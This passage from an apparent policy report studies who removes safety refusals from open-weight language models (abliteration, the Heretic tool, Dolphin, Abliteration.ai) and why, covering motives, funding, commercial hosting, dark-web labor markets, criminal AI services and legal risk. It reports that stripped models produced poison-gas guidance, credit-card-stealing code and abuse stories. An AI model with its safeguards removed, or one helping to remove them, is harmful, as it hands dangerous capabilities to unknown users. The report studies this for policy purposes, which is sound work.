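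Weidmann, Heretic's developer, was more concerned with power. He told NPR that a model processes and retrieves information, much like a search engine, and that criminals use it because people can use tools for anything. He objected to a "very small set of entities" deciding what was acceptable, which he said created a stifling intellectual climate. He also feared that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, existing power structures would become permanent. In his last GitHub post, quoted by Free Press Journal, he warned that people may slowly come to understand everything around them by way of AI. He called independent efforts to shape it "nothing less than the fight for humanity in you."

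Developers could weaken the objection to their values by refusing less often on political and moral questions, or by letting owners adjust the settings. Neither would satisfy someone who shares Weidmann's view, because the developer would still choose which settings to offer. Restrictions may even make that person more determined. Weidmann was working on ways to keep his tool available if sites such as Hugging Face removed abliterated models. Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, whatever its merits, also resembles the situation he warned about.

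A third of the open-source contributors in Lakhani and Wolf's survey gave the belief that source code should be open as one of their main reasons for contributing, so principle can motivate a good deal of unpaid technical work. The survey doesn't show how many producers share Hartford's or Weidmann's principles, though, and people can believe in open code without supporting the removal of safeguards.

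### The reply about foreseeable misuse

The ownership argument is persuasive about what people do with their own copy, but publishing an altered copy for strangers needs a separate defense. Hartford tells readers that they are responsible for what they do with the output, as they would be with a knife. That is true, but a supplier who can predict the misuse may share the responsibility.

Some misuse is easy to predict. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) describes tests by the Financial Times and the security company Alice in which an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about releasing a poisonous gas in a crowded space, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories depicting child sexual abuse. The law firm Akerman reports Weidmann's own estimate that people had used Heretic to make over 3,500 altered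 models, with 13 million downloads in total. The count of models probably includes repackaged copies, since 10a Labs' data to early March imply only about 820 originals, and one person can account for many downloads. But if the 13 million downloads came from 500,000 people, and one in 10,000 of them wanted to hurt somebody, there would be 50 such people. A producer could expect them to exist without knowing who they were.

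The legitimate uses also don't require removing every safeguard. A novelist can write a convincing poisoner without a method that works. Producers could publish models that write dark fiction but still refuse detailed help with weapons, which would be consistent with Hartford's own idea of adding chosen values to a neutral base. This would take more skill than removing all refusals, and someone else could later strip out the remaining ones. But a careless or impulsive user would have to take one more step to get the answer.

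Producers' best response is that they add little to the danger. Much of the information a small model provides is already in libraries and search results, and people can jailbreak the original model, as Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 showed. This is a good defense of an uncensored 8-billion-parameter chatbot, but it gets weaker as models improve, because a search engine can't write a new browser exploit and an uncensored copy spares unskilled users from finding a jailbreak. Weidmann's worry about concentrated power doesn't weaken in the same way, because exclusive access becomes more valuable as models become more capable. But more capable models can also do more damage when misused, and people who agree on the facts could still disagree about which risk is worse.

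A producer who accepted the reply could keep uncensoring small models and leave the most capable ones alone. That would barely change the number of uncensored models, but it could have a large effect on the few that pose a serious risk.

### Intent to harm

Most of the evidence of bad intent concerns users. Michigan Public, citing the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit that studies terrorism, reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. The claim may be a boast, and even if it is true, it isn't evidence of why someone made the model.

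A person planning a fraud or an attack needs a working model but has little reason to publish it. Publishing takes time, may attract attention and gives rivals the same tool. Malice is therefore probably rarer among the people who produce these models than among those who download them. Exceptions include people who want to cause general disorder or advertise a paid criminal service.

An attacker has more reason to strip a model's safety features when the model is more capable, because there is more to gain. A real chance of punishment weakens that motive. A plentiful supply of free uncensored models makes attackers less likely to uncensor new ones, because they can use someone else's. The worrying exception is a skilled group that alters a very capable model and keeps it private. Such a group would not show up in counts of public repositories and would not volunteer for an interview.

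### What money does to unpaid work

Paying people for something they do for its own sake can backfire, an effect economists call motivation crowding-out. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini demonstrated it in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), with 180 Israeli high school students who went door to door in pairs collecting for charity. One group received no pay. The researchers promised a second group 1 percent of what it collected and a third 10 percent, and told the students that this money would not come out of the donations.

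| Reward | Average collected per pair (shekels) |
|---|---|
| None | 239 |
| 1 percent | 154 |
| 10 percent | 219 |

Students offered the small payment collected about 36 percent less than unpaid students. Those offered the larger payment collected 8 percent less, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 30 pairs in each group. One explanation is that payment made the students see the task as a badly paid job rather than as helping a charity.

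Paying producers may reduce their enjoyment of the work, so payment increases their incentive to work only when it exceeds the value of the enjoyment lost. If a $20 tip reduces the value of a producer's enjoyment from $50 to $10, the producer ends up $20 worse off. A $200 payment with the same loss of enjoyment would leave them better off.

Collecting for charity is very different from programming, and the evidence from open source is more mixed. About 40 percent of Lakhani and Wolf's respondents were paid to contribute, and they put in more hours than the volunteers. Companies may have hired the keenest people, so this doesn't prove that pay increased anyone's effort. Jeffrey Roberts, Il-Horn Hann and Sandra Slaughter followed contributors to the Apache software projects in *Understanding the Motivations, Participation, and Performance of Open Source Software Developers* (2006). They found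 no sign that pay reduced intrinsic motivation, and paid contributors did more than average.

GitHub Sponsors provides a closer test because it resembles the donations that some producers invite. GitHub launched it in 2019 to let people and companies give money to developers. In *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (2023), Annamaria Conti and colleagues compared how developers' activity changed over time. Those who signed up became more productive after the launch, although signing up did not guarantee them money. Once developers received a sponsorship, they created fewer new repositories, and this lasting drop did not depend on how much they received. They also did less community work, but their coding effort did not fall. The overall effect on innovation still appeared positive.

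Crowding-out therefore seems real but partial, since money changed what developers did more than how much they did. If producers responded the same way, donations might lead them to put more effort into models their supporters already like and publish fewer new ones. The analogy is imperfect because a new repository on GitHub often represents a new idea, while one on Hugging Face may be the same procedure applied to another model.

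Crowding-out also applies to the activity being paid for. A bounty for reporting flaws might make voluntary testing feel like a job, but it gives a producer no particular reason to enjoy uncensoring less. A producer motivated by curiosity could accept the bounty and still uncensor models in their spare time, while one who shares Weidmann's beliefs might refuse it because the work would strengthen controls they object to.

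## Legal income from uncensored models

Some people make money from uncensored models, and they can do it openly. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that no US federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into a model. But few cases are documented, and most of the visible money goes to companies that run models for customers. Little is known about how much of it reaches the people who remove the safeguards.

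### Donations and sponsored computing

Hartford and the other producers who ask for donations don't seem to have published how much they raise. The amounts are probably small, since nobody has to pay. If 5,000 people download a model and one in 500 sends $5, its producer gets $50.

Andreessen Horowitz, a large Silicon Valley venture capital firm, gave Hartford more substantial help through a grant program for open-source AI developers, which it launched in August 2023. The announcement, *Supporting the Open Source AI Community* (Bornstein and Radovanovic, 2023), lists "removing censorship from LLM [large language model] outputs" among examples of valuable work by small teams. The firm took no stake in the projects and didn't disclose the amounts.

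Hartford used the grant for Dolphin, which began as an open version of Microsoft's Orca model and grew into a family of uncensored models. "They paid for the required compute to complete the project," he said in 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*. Andreessen Horowitz had no control over the work, beyond deciding whether Hartford should thank it publicly. It also planned a networking dinner for recipients, hoping some would come up with startup ideas.

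By Hartford's account, the grant covered the computing bill but not his time. It made the project easier to justify, but he still had to want to spend the hours on it.

AI Grant, a comparable program, offers open-source projects unconditional grants of $5,000 to $50,000 in cash or computing. The smallest grant would cover 24 training runs like the one for Hartford's smallest WizardLM model, at about $208 each. The largest would cover the computing to uncensor GLM-5.3 about 11 times at $4,400 each, or 41 times at an experienced team's cost of $1,200.

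AI Grant gave one of its awards to a developer of GGUF, the file format that most people who repackage models use. Such work makes all compressed models easier to share, so a funder can help uncensored models spread without intending to.

### What a month of donations is worth

A hypothetical producer has 40 supporters who each give $5 a month. The donation site keeps 10 percent, which leaves $180. Each month the producer spends $80 on rented processors and works 25 hours uncensoring and testing small models. The remaining $100 works out to $4 an hour.

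At $50 an hour, a modest wage for an American software developer, the producer would have earned $1,250 for those 25 hours. The producer is in effect giving up $1,150 a month for a hobby, and would need about 296 supporters to match the wage.

The return depends heavily on the method and the model's size. The figures below are hypothetical, except for the large model's computing cost, which is the low estimate for GLM-5.3.

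| Work done in the month | Donations after fees | Computing | Hours | Return per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, mostly by hand | $180 | $80 | 25 | $4 |
| The same models with an automated tool | $180 | $80 | 5 | $20 |
| One very large model | $180 | $1,200 | 20 | –$51 |
| One very large model, sponsor pays for computing | $180 | $0 | 20 | $9 |

Automation raises the hourly return fivefold here, but only if supporters keep giving. They may stop once they can run the tool themselves or choose among dozens of similar models. With a very large model, the producer loses $1,020, even before counting the value of their time. A sponsor removes that loss, but the resulting $9 an hour is still far below the wage.

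### Why producers can't charge for copies

If a producer sells the model instead of asking for donations, the first buyer can post a copy for anyone else to download for free, since further copies cost almost nothing to make. A license that forbids sharing would be hard to enforce, especially for a producer who publishes under a pseudonym and doesn't want to appear in court.

Developers can get around this problem by getting paid before they make the model. Venice.ai, which sells access to about 144 AI models, commissioned Hartford to make an uncensored version of a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral. The Venice Edition reportedly refused only 2.2 percent of the requests in a test. According to 10a Labs, other people then made 73 repackaged copies, about 30 times the average for an original model. Venice earns nothing when someone runs one of those copies at home.

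Venice made little effort to stop people from using the model for free. OpenRouter's *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop* (2025) advertised free access to it through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to models run by many companies. The free copies may advertise Venice, since they carry its name. 10a Labs also found 77 GitHub projects that use either Venice's own service or the Venice Edition, but it doesn't separate the two, so it is unclear how many bring in money.

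Venice lists a price of $0.20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input for Venice Uncensored 1.1, and $0.50 for a role-play model. Someone who sent the cheaper model a million tokens a day, or roughly 750,000 words, would pay about $6 a month plus the charge for its answers. At these prices, a host needs many customers before it can pay anyone much. If Hartford received a 10 percent royalty, which is purely an assumption, customers would have to send the cheaper model 250 billion tokens a month for him to earn $5,000.

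The role-play model costs two and a half times as much as the basic one, even though it builds on the Venice Edition and should cost about the same to run. Venice evidently thinks some customers will pay extra for a model suited to a particular use. That model was also a joint project with Hartford's Dolphin group. A computing company called Targon provided eight high-end processors for the training, according to Dolphin's *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF*. A well-known producer can therefore get help from a customer and a sponsor on the same project.

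The fee for the original commission doesn't seem to be public. It shouldn't exceed what Venice would have to spend to get an equally good model another way, and that cost has fallen sharply for basic uncensoring. The Venice Edition came out before Heretic, a free tool that Venice can use without hiring its developer. Venice now also sells access to a GLM model altered with Heretic. Commissions for only removing refusals are probably worth less than they were in mid-2025, but producers can still sell other improvements, such as making a model write better fiction.

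### Selling access by subscription

Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, has built its whole business around models that don't refuse requests. On August 31, 2026, it released a version of GLM-5.3 with many of the usual safeguards removed. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that customers can use it in a web browser or connect it to their own software. The company is targeting security testers and developers who are tired of other models refusing harmless requests.

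Abliteration's co-founder Devon argues that defenders have to imitate attackers to "move as fast as possible." Attackers could presumably use the service for the same reason. Wright (2026) recounts in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* that TechCrunch got the service to write code that steals passwords from Chrome. The company told Wright that its models still won't produce text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm.

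The reported price of $20 a month is less certain than the service's existence. The price comes from *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026), published by a small site called Auton AI News. Wright's two articles for Gizmodo, a much better established outlet, give no price. Mills also says the company incorporated in March 2026 and launched in September, while Wright says it was already a startup in 2025. Both could be right about the founding, since people often start a business before they incorporate it. But the GLM-5.3 release was labeled version 2, so the service probably started before September.

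If the price is right, the subscription makes sense even though other uncensored versions of GLM-5.3 are free to download. Few people own a machine that can run the model. If it needs eight processors rented at $2 an hour each, $20 would pay for 75 minutes. A host can spread the cost of its machines over many customers because most are idle at any given moment. Abliteration also offers businesses extras such as audit logs and custom redaction rules.

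Removal is a small part of what the customer pays for. At $20 each, the first month's payments from 60 to 220 subscribers would cover the estimated $1,200 to $4,400 of computing, before the cost of running the service. The host then has no more removal to pay for until it adds another model. Abliteration says it uncensored GLM-5.3 itself, though Fame Systems notes that outsiders can't verify this. A host could also take somebody else's free copy and spend its money on servers, and the producer of that copy might get nothing.

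Abliteration added a cheaper model on October 23, based on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Earlier that week, researchers had disclosed two major flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70 percent of websites. Interest in hacking tools was presumably high among people fixing websites and people attacking them. Wright doesn't say how many customers signed up, so it isn't clear whether the business makes a profit.

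### Paid requests for image models

The best data on individual payments come from Civitai, a site where people share AI models that make images. Its users can post a "bounty," an offer to pay someone for making something, not for reporting a flaw. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. Buyers offered Buzz, a site currency that cost a dollar per 1,000 units.

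About 62 percent of the requests were for LoRAs, small add-on files that teach an image model to produce something specific, such as a character, a person or a style. Someone who wants a different character needs a different LoRA, whereas one good uncensored copy of a language model can serve everyone who wants that model to stop refusing. Image buyers therefore keep needing custom work, which ought to be easier to charge for.

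The pay was still tiny, averaging $6.00 for bounties involving adult content and $5.30 for the rest. The standard deviations were above $10 in both groups, so a few larger payments must have pulled the averages up. The bounties paid about $27,300 in total, or roughly $1,760 a month across the whole site, enough to hire a software developer for about 35 hours at $50 an hour.

Creators compete for each bounty, so some do the work and earn nothing. If two equally skilled people each spend an hour on a request that pays the overall average of $5.63, each can expect to earn about $2.80. The winner is paid in Buzz, which is worth less than cash to someone who doesn't want to spend it on the site. The figures leave out private payments, which buyers sometimes discussed in the comments. Even if the true total were five times higher, it would pay for only about one full-time developer.

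Of the 4,847 requests, 323 (6.7 percent) sought deepfakes, meaning generated images of real people, and 289 of those targeted women. Only 24 of the deepfake requests counted as explicit, but this probably understates the sexual use, because someone who obtains a LoRA with an innocent request can use it later to make explicit pictures. The researchers checked each suspected deepfake by hand, but they used an AI model to find them. For requests with explicit images, the model was given only the titles and descriptions, so it may have missed some.

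Most deepfake models don't seem to have come from these paid requests. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found over 34,000 models on Civitai labeled as intended to generate a celebrity, with almost 15 million downloads. Even if each of the 323 deepfake requests had produced ten different models, they would account for less than a tenth of the models found. Creators could also earn Buzz in other ways, so they may have had a financial motive for making some of the rest.

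### Pressure from payment companies

Civitai banned bounties for images of real people in August 2024. Ghosh and colleagues found that the requests continued. Payment companies had more influence, because they could stop the site from taking money.

Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai first stopped creators from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that users still lost the ability to buy Buzz by credit card on May 23, 2025.

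Civitai then banned all models designed to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited new laws in the United States and Europe as part of the reason, but also told users in its announcement that the change was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners." The timing makes it likely that the payment companies decided the matter, even if the laws also favored a ban.

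It is unclear how much this reduced the work, since the bounty data end nearly four months before the cutoff. Many creators moved their models to a rival site, Tensor.Art, so at least some of the supply survived. A payment company could seriously damage a subscription service like Abliteration, which needs money every month to run its machines, but it has little power over a producer who posts free models on Hugging Face and pays for computing out of a salary.

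### Income that attracts people and income that keeps them

Money can affect whether someone starts uncensoring models and how much an existing producer does. There is little evidence that it brings many people in. Most producers publish one model, which is a poor way to attract paying supporters. Hartford had released uncensored models and written his essay by May 2023, about three months before Andreessen Horowitz announced his grant. The commission from Venice came later still.

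Some newcomers may hope that attention will lead to paid work, and they have a few examples to encourage them. In *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation*, Radovanovic and Bornstein (2025) announced a 2025 grant from Andreessen Horowitz to Pliny, a pseudonymous researcher famous for jailbreaking models. Pliny specializes in prompts rather than weights, but the case shows that a reputation for getting around safeguards can attract money. A consulting client might pay for the same skills. However, the typical producer's chance of earning such income is probably very low, and Heretic has made it harder to stand out.

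Income looks more important for keeping active producers working on expensive models. Someone who enjoys the work may give up a weekend for it but refuse to spend $1,200 on computing. A grant or borrowed processors can remove that expense, even though the support is worth far less than a normal wage. If sponsors withdrew, the number of small uncensored models might barely change, but fewer volunteers could afford to work on models the size of GLM-5.3.

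Companies respond more directly to income. If Abliteration stopped making money, it would presumably stop uncensoring new models, whatever its founders believe. The public might not have fewer models to download, however, because a company that sells access has a good reason not to release its altered weights.

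## What cybercrime labor markets show

Criminals are another possible source of income for producers. A gang that writes scam emails or malware could use a model that never refuses. Some gangs already hire programmers through forums on the dark web, where visitors and site owners can hide who they are. If these groups paid well for uncensoring, anyone trying to draw producers into legal work would have to compete with criminal wages.

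### Pay in dark web job ads

The most detailed figures come from Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company. *Come to the dark side*, published on its research site Securelist, covers 155 forums from January 2020 to June 2022. Kaspersky found about 200,000 employment-related posts of all kinds, though a press release gave the number as 227,000 (Kaspersky, 2023). The company then analyzed 867 posts about IT work, 638 of them vacancies and 229 résumés. Developers accounted for 61 percent of these posts, people who break into computer systems for 16 percent and designers for 10 percent.

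Just over 160 of the ads stated a salary:

| Job | Median monthly pay |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineer (takes software apart to learn how it works) | $4,000 |
| Attacker | $2,500 |
| Developer | $2,000 |
| Analyst | $1,750 |
| IT administrator | $1,500 |
| Tester | $1,500 |
| Designer | $1,300 |

Kaspersky found no significant difference between these medians and legal IT pay. The article doesn't list the legal salaries, but one ad it reproduces gives a rough idea. A Russian bank was recruiting on a dark web forum for an ordinary job with a contract and health insurance. It offered a remote developer in Samara 125,000 rubles a month before tax, plus a 10 percent annual bonus. At Kaspersky's exchange rate that is about $1,830 a month, so the median criminal developer job paid only 9 percent more.

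That difference comes to about $2,000 a year. If a worker would pay $100,000 to avoid a penalty, a 2 percent annual chance of that penalty would cancel out the difference. An American developer would take a large pay cut, since $2,000 a month for 160 hours of work is $12.50 an hour.

The highest advertised salaries give a very different impression. One developer ad offered $20,000 a month, but another offered $200. Recruiters often wrote "up to," and some counted bonuses or a share of the ransom, which the worker gets only if an attack succeeds. One ad promised up to $100,000 a month for "fully legal" security testing, and Kaspersky left it out of the statistics because it looked suspicious. These recruiters risk little by exaggerating, because a worker without a contract can't sue them.

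In a more believable ad, a group sought someone to hide malware from antivirus programs. Applicants had to pass two tests and then a two-week trial at $40 per file. Those who passed would earn $800 to $1,500 a week, or roughly $3,500 to $6,500 a month. Skilled people can evidently earn more than the median pay, but they have to trust an anonymous employer to pay them.

The medians are not very reliable, because they rest on an average of about 23 ads per job, and ads that state a salary may differ from the rest. Nobody knows how many of the advertised jobs were filled or what the workers were paid. Kaspersky also chose the forums and keywords, and it sells a service that monitors the dark web, which gives it a reason to make this market look large. Its finding that crime pays no better than legal work is more credible because it runs against that interest.

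People who take these jobs despite the risk often have worse legal job options than the average IT worker. Kaspersky mentions candidates who lack a degree, have a criminal record, want flexible hours, or don't think about the consequences. By contrast, half of the jailbreakers Inie and colleagues interviewed had postgraduate degrees. If producers are more like the jailbreakers, as at least the early ones plausibly are, criminal wages at these levels would tempt few of them.

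### Layoffs and weak job markets

Kaspersky's later report, *Dark web attracts laid-off workers, teenagers, and elite talent* (2025), covers 2,225 posts from January 2023 to June 2025. It reports that the number of posts doubled between the first quarters of 2023 and 2024, then stayed at that level in early 2025. The median job seeker was 24, and 69 percent named no preferred field. Résumés outnumbered vacancies 55 to 45 percent in 2025, which Kaspersky attributes to layoffs and an influx of younger candidates.

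The data don't establish that layoffs were responsible. Kaspersky's *What does the dark web job market look like in 2025* gives the same split of 55 percent résumés to 45 percent vacancies for the entire period, with the surplus of résumés most noticeable at the end of 2023. In the earlier study, only 17 percent of employment posts came from job seekers. But one study counted 200,000 posts and the other about 2,200, so their selection methods must have been very different, and the increase from 17 to 55 percent may not reflect any change in the job market.

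The doubling also comes from a small sample, averaging about 220 posts a quarter, so the opening or closing of one busy forum could noticeably change the count. ReliaQuest, another security company, found similar growth in 2024 but not the same leveling off. According to SecurityBrief UK, ReliaQuest's count of job posts on forums such as Exploit and RAMP more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, and the 2025 count had already matched the 2024 total by mid-year.

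Kaspersky's best example of hardship driving people to crime is March 2020, when the pandemic cost many people their income. Six percent of all posts in the 30-month study appeared that month, nearly double the monthly average. One job seeker wrote of being in quarantine without cash. But employers also posted more that month, which job losses don't easily explain, and people stuck at home had more time for forums. The increase didn't last, and posting over the whole of 2020 was close to average, with 41 percent of the posts in 40 percent of the study period.

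The evidence is better for crime in general. In *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil* (2022), Diogo Britto, Paolo Pinotti and Breno Sampaio compared workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs with similar workers who kept theirs. Because a mass layoff has little to do with any one worker's behavior, the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of losing a job. Job loss raised the probability of committing a crime by 23 percent, an increase driven by young workers. Unemployment benefits offset the effect while they lasted.

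A similar effect is reasonable to expect for cybercrime, but its size could be very different. Britto and colleagues relied on court records, which would miss most cybercrime because police identify so few offenders. A laid-off Brazilian factory worker also has different skills and opportunities from a laid-off programmer.

The effect on uncensoring is harder to predict. Losing a job gives a programmer more time for hobbies, but it also makes them need money, which uncensoring rarely provides. They might spend the extra hours on freelance work or, if Kaspersky is right, on dark web jobs.

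### Boredom and burnout

Criminal work may also be less exciting than outsiders think. Collier, Clayton and colleagues, in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, held 11 interviews with people who ran "booters," services that knock websites or rival gamers offline for a fee. They also searched an archive of more than 70 million posts from forums and chat channels. The interviewees spent most of their time on tedious jobs such as keeping servers running. These businesses also have to answer customers and find a new hosting company whenever one bans them. Forum moderators, who read large numbers of posts and complaints, often earned around $20 a month.

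The work brings little status because hacker communities admire technical skill, and customer service shows very little of it. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, says that people are far more likely to leave these communities through burnout than through the justice system. A few interviews in one part of cybercrime can't establish how common this is. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020), on the same blog, also acknowledges that the researchers set out to look for boring work. They found good evidence that such work exists and wears some people out, but a person who writes new exploits may have a much more interesting job.

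Parts of uncensoring probably feel similar. Running Heretic on model after model must be repetitive, and handling the largest repackager's queue of public requests looks a lot like customer service.

Burnout disrupts booters more than it disrupts the supply of uncensored models, though. A booter needs constant attention, and Collier and colleagues describe a shortage of competent people willing to manage the servers. When one of them leaves, the service can quickly lose its customers. When a producer of uncensored models burns out, new uploads stop, but the old models stay in circulation without further work. Companies that host uncensored models for subscribers are more like booters, because somebody has to keep the service running.

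Collier and colleagues suggest that repeatedly shutting down criminal services may work better than people assume, because rebuilding them is so tedious. Hugging Face offers a possible parallel. After 10a Labs collected its data, the second-largest repackager's profile disappeared from the site, along with its 936 uncensored copies. Uploading them again would be dull work, and someone who earns nothing from it has less reason to bother than a booter operator with paying customers. But other people had already downloaded and copied some of the models, and they didn't have to rebuild anything.

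### Whether criminals hire producers

Criminals clearly want AI skills, but there is little sign that they hire people to uncensor models. Developers were most in demand in Kaspersky's later study, at 17 percent of vacancies, followed by people who test networks for weaknesses (12 percent) and money launderers (11 percent). None of the leading jobs involved altering AI models. ReliaQuest shows a post on the Exploit forum seeking an AI expert, but that term could cover almost any kind of AI work.

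Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that since January 2026 more forum members have been offering to hire or team up with AI specialists. Several recruiters wanted prompt engineers, and one asked for experience with OpenAI's models. Prompt engineers get results by writing good inputs, which is closer to jailbreaking than to changing a model's weights. Another forum member, who had announced an AI tool for card fraud and malware, offered $50 for AI utilities that others built and shared. Sophos also found people worrying that AI would take paid work such as writing malware, so the criminal job market may not be growing for everyone.

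Evidence from early criminal AI services supports the same conclusion. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied 14 services sold on underground markets in 2023 and 198 malicious projects on two public chatbot sites. They obtained nine of the services by buying them or asking for free samples, then worked out what each one ran on.

Six of the nine services appear to have used OpenAI's models, and two were essentially jailbreak prompts for sale. Only FreedomGPT seems to have relied on a downloadable uncensored model, which was free on Hugging Face. Of the 198 projects, 196 used models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Lin and colleagues classify five of the services as using uncensored models, but their uncensored category includes two older OpenAI models that no hobbyist had altered and that answered harmful requests without a jailbreak.

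The best-known service, WormGPT, took in $28,325 in less than two months, judging by payments the researchers traced to its cryptocurrency addresses. Some of that money may have come from buyers who never got access, since Lin and colleagues paid and received nothing, and other customers had the same complaint. WormGPT's sellers said it ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model whose developer had never trained it to refuse. If so, the service could have earned the money without a producer removing any safety features.

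Three of the nine services stopped working when OpenAI retired the older models in January 2024. Downloaded models would have kept working, but some sellers have still moved towards hosted ones. The security company Rapid7 describes how FraudGPT changed from a standalone model to a simple interface for jailbroken commercial models. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* concludes that most criminals prefer to misuse existing models and tools because this is cheaper, faster and more reliable than building their own. Both companies sell security services and rely on their own reading of the forums, but they have no obvious reason to understate how much criminals invest in AI.

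### Free models in paid products

A later study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), looked specifically at uncensored models. It searched 16,106 listings on three underground forums and found 32 that involved such models. Twenty advertised applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to services like WormGPT from free models. These users gave other criminals their labor for free, much as producers on Hugging Face give away theirs, and undercut anyone who hoped to charge for it.

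The same team found 52 web applications that used uncensored models, mostly for erotic role-play. Their broad definition of an uncensored model includes Mistral's original 7-billion-parameter model, which was released without refusal training and accounts for 19 million downloads. Muah.AI, one of the role-play sites, charged $19.99 to $99.99 a month. It had renamed two of Hartford's Dolphin models so that customers wouldn't recognize them as free ones, and there is no indication that Hartford received a share of the revenue. The researchers counted 183 people who mentioned paying for a membership and over 14,000 active users.

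Many of these businesses apparently don't ask permission to use the models. Of the 98 uncensored models behind the 52 applications, 25 had licenses that forbid commercial use, and nearly half of the applications used at least one of those 25. A company that had paid the producer would probably have obtained a suitable license. But the restriction may come from the developer of the original model, in which case the producer couldn't have sold permission.

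A few companies make their own models. WhiteRabbitNeo produced several for attacking and testing computer systems, and DreamGen made some for fiction and role-play. Both put models on Hugging Face and run commercial websites. These companies may well employ people to do what volunteers do elsewhere, but they operate openly, unlike the gangs whose job ads Kaspersky studied.

10a Labs found more signs of malicious use in code on GitHub. Of the 1,643 applications it identified that use or recommend uncensored models, it classified 411, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or malware, and the other 1,232 as ambiguous. As with its count of producers, it relied on an AI model whose decisions nobody checked.

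Lin and colleagues had reached a much lower figure in 2025. Two security professionals spent a week reading code on GitHub and found 229 applications built on uncensored models. They considered 14 of these malicious, or 6 percent, all for erotic role-play or stories. They thought most of the rest had benign purposes, a category that doesn't appear in 10a Labs' results. Some of the gap could reflect real growth in hacking tools, but the two teams also searched differently and counted different things as malicious. The 25 percent figure is best treated as tentative, because it rests on one AI model's classification of what these applications are for.

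Even if all 411 are malicious, they show demand for free models, not for producers. In one example from 10a Labs, a GitHub user published a hacking assistant and a malware generator that both ran on an older Dolphin model. The user didn't modify the model further, and the malicious part was in the instructions and software around it.

### What the data can't show about payment

None of these studies could detect private payments to producers. A forum post may lead to a deal in private messages, and code on GitHub doesn't show whether anyone paid for it. WormGPT's $28,325 was the seller's revenue. The cryptocurrency records that Lin and colleagues examined cover incoming payments, so they don't show what the seller spent on staff or servers.

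A group that paid for its own uncensored model would also have good reason to keep it secret. The lack of job ads is therefore weak evidence about the most capable criminals, who may recruit people they already know. It is stronger evidence about ordinary fraudsters, who can download what they need and would gain little by hiring someone.

Collier and colleagues describe how people made money from Zeus, a program for stealing bank logins. It originally sold for several thousand dollars a copy. After its source code leaked, nobody could charge for the program itself, so people began charging a monthly fee to configure and maintain it. Producers of uncensored models give them away from the start, so the Zeus case suggests that criminals could still pay for setup, hosting or extra training on malware, but have little reason to pay for removing refusals from a popular model.

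The main exception would be a very capable new model that nobody has uncensored yet. A criminal group might pay for an early uncensored version, but modified versions of GLM-5.3 appeared within days, and few groups would pay much for a head start of less than a week. The price could rise if producers stopped releasing the largest models for free.

### Legal risk, anonymity and approval

The two kinds of work also differ in ways other than pay:

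| | Criminal IT work | Publishing an uncensored text model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal risk | Prosecution and prison | Low in the United States, less certain elsewhere |
| Anonymity | Needed to avoid arrest | Optional |
| Pay | Medians of $1,300 to $4,000 a month | Usually nothing |
| Social approval | Mostly limited to other criminals | Mixed, with some public support |

In the United States, publishing a text model that rarely refuses appears to be lawful, since no federal policy requires particular safeguards. A producer who knowingly helped a particular person commit fraud could still be charged as an accomplice, just as a supplier of any other tool could. Posting a general-purpose model for strangers is much less directly connected to any fraud, and a prosecutor would have trouble showing that the producer intended the fraud.

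The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document them, among other duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on those duties only if the changes use more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Abliteration uses a tiny fraction of that, so most producers probably don't have these duties. National criminal laws could still apply.

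The law is riskier or less clear in other countries. China's 2023 rules on generative AI make companies that offer it to the public responsible for preventing banned content, so hosting an uncensored chatbot there would be dangerous. The rules apply less obviously to someone who only posts weights on a foreign website. Canada's ban on child sexual abuse material covers some written works as well as pictures. A model isn't a written work, but a producer who advertised one for writing such material would be taking a serious risk.

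Producers can also break rules without committing a crime. Lin and colleagues argue in the 2025 study that uploading uncensored models violates Hugging Face's content policy, and note that the site acts only on user reports. The original developer's license may also impose limits. The likely penalty is losing a page or an account, or at worst a lawsuit.

This low risk lets producers work in public. Hartford and Weidmann used their own names, explained their reasons openly and attracted supporters, including a venture capital firm in Hartford's case. Criminal developers can't cite their ransomware attacks when applying for legitimate jobs. A producer who moved into crime would therefore give up a clean record and have to hide the work that earned them a reputation.

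A small increase in legal risk could deter many casual producers. Suppose a new law created a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $50,000 fine for each published model. The expected fine would be $50, twice the $25 worth of effort that a small model might take with an automated tool. Many people who upload a model out of mild curiosity would presumably stop. Someone with Weidmann's beliefs might continue under a pseudonym, and would then have less to lose by accepting money from criminals.

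## How security researchers respond to bug bounty prices

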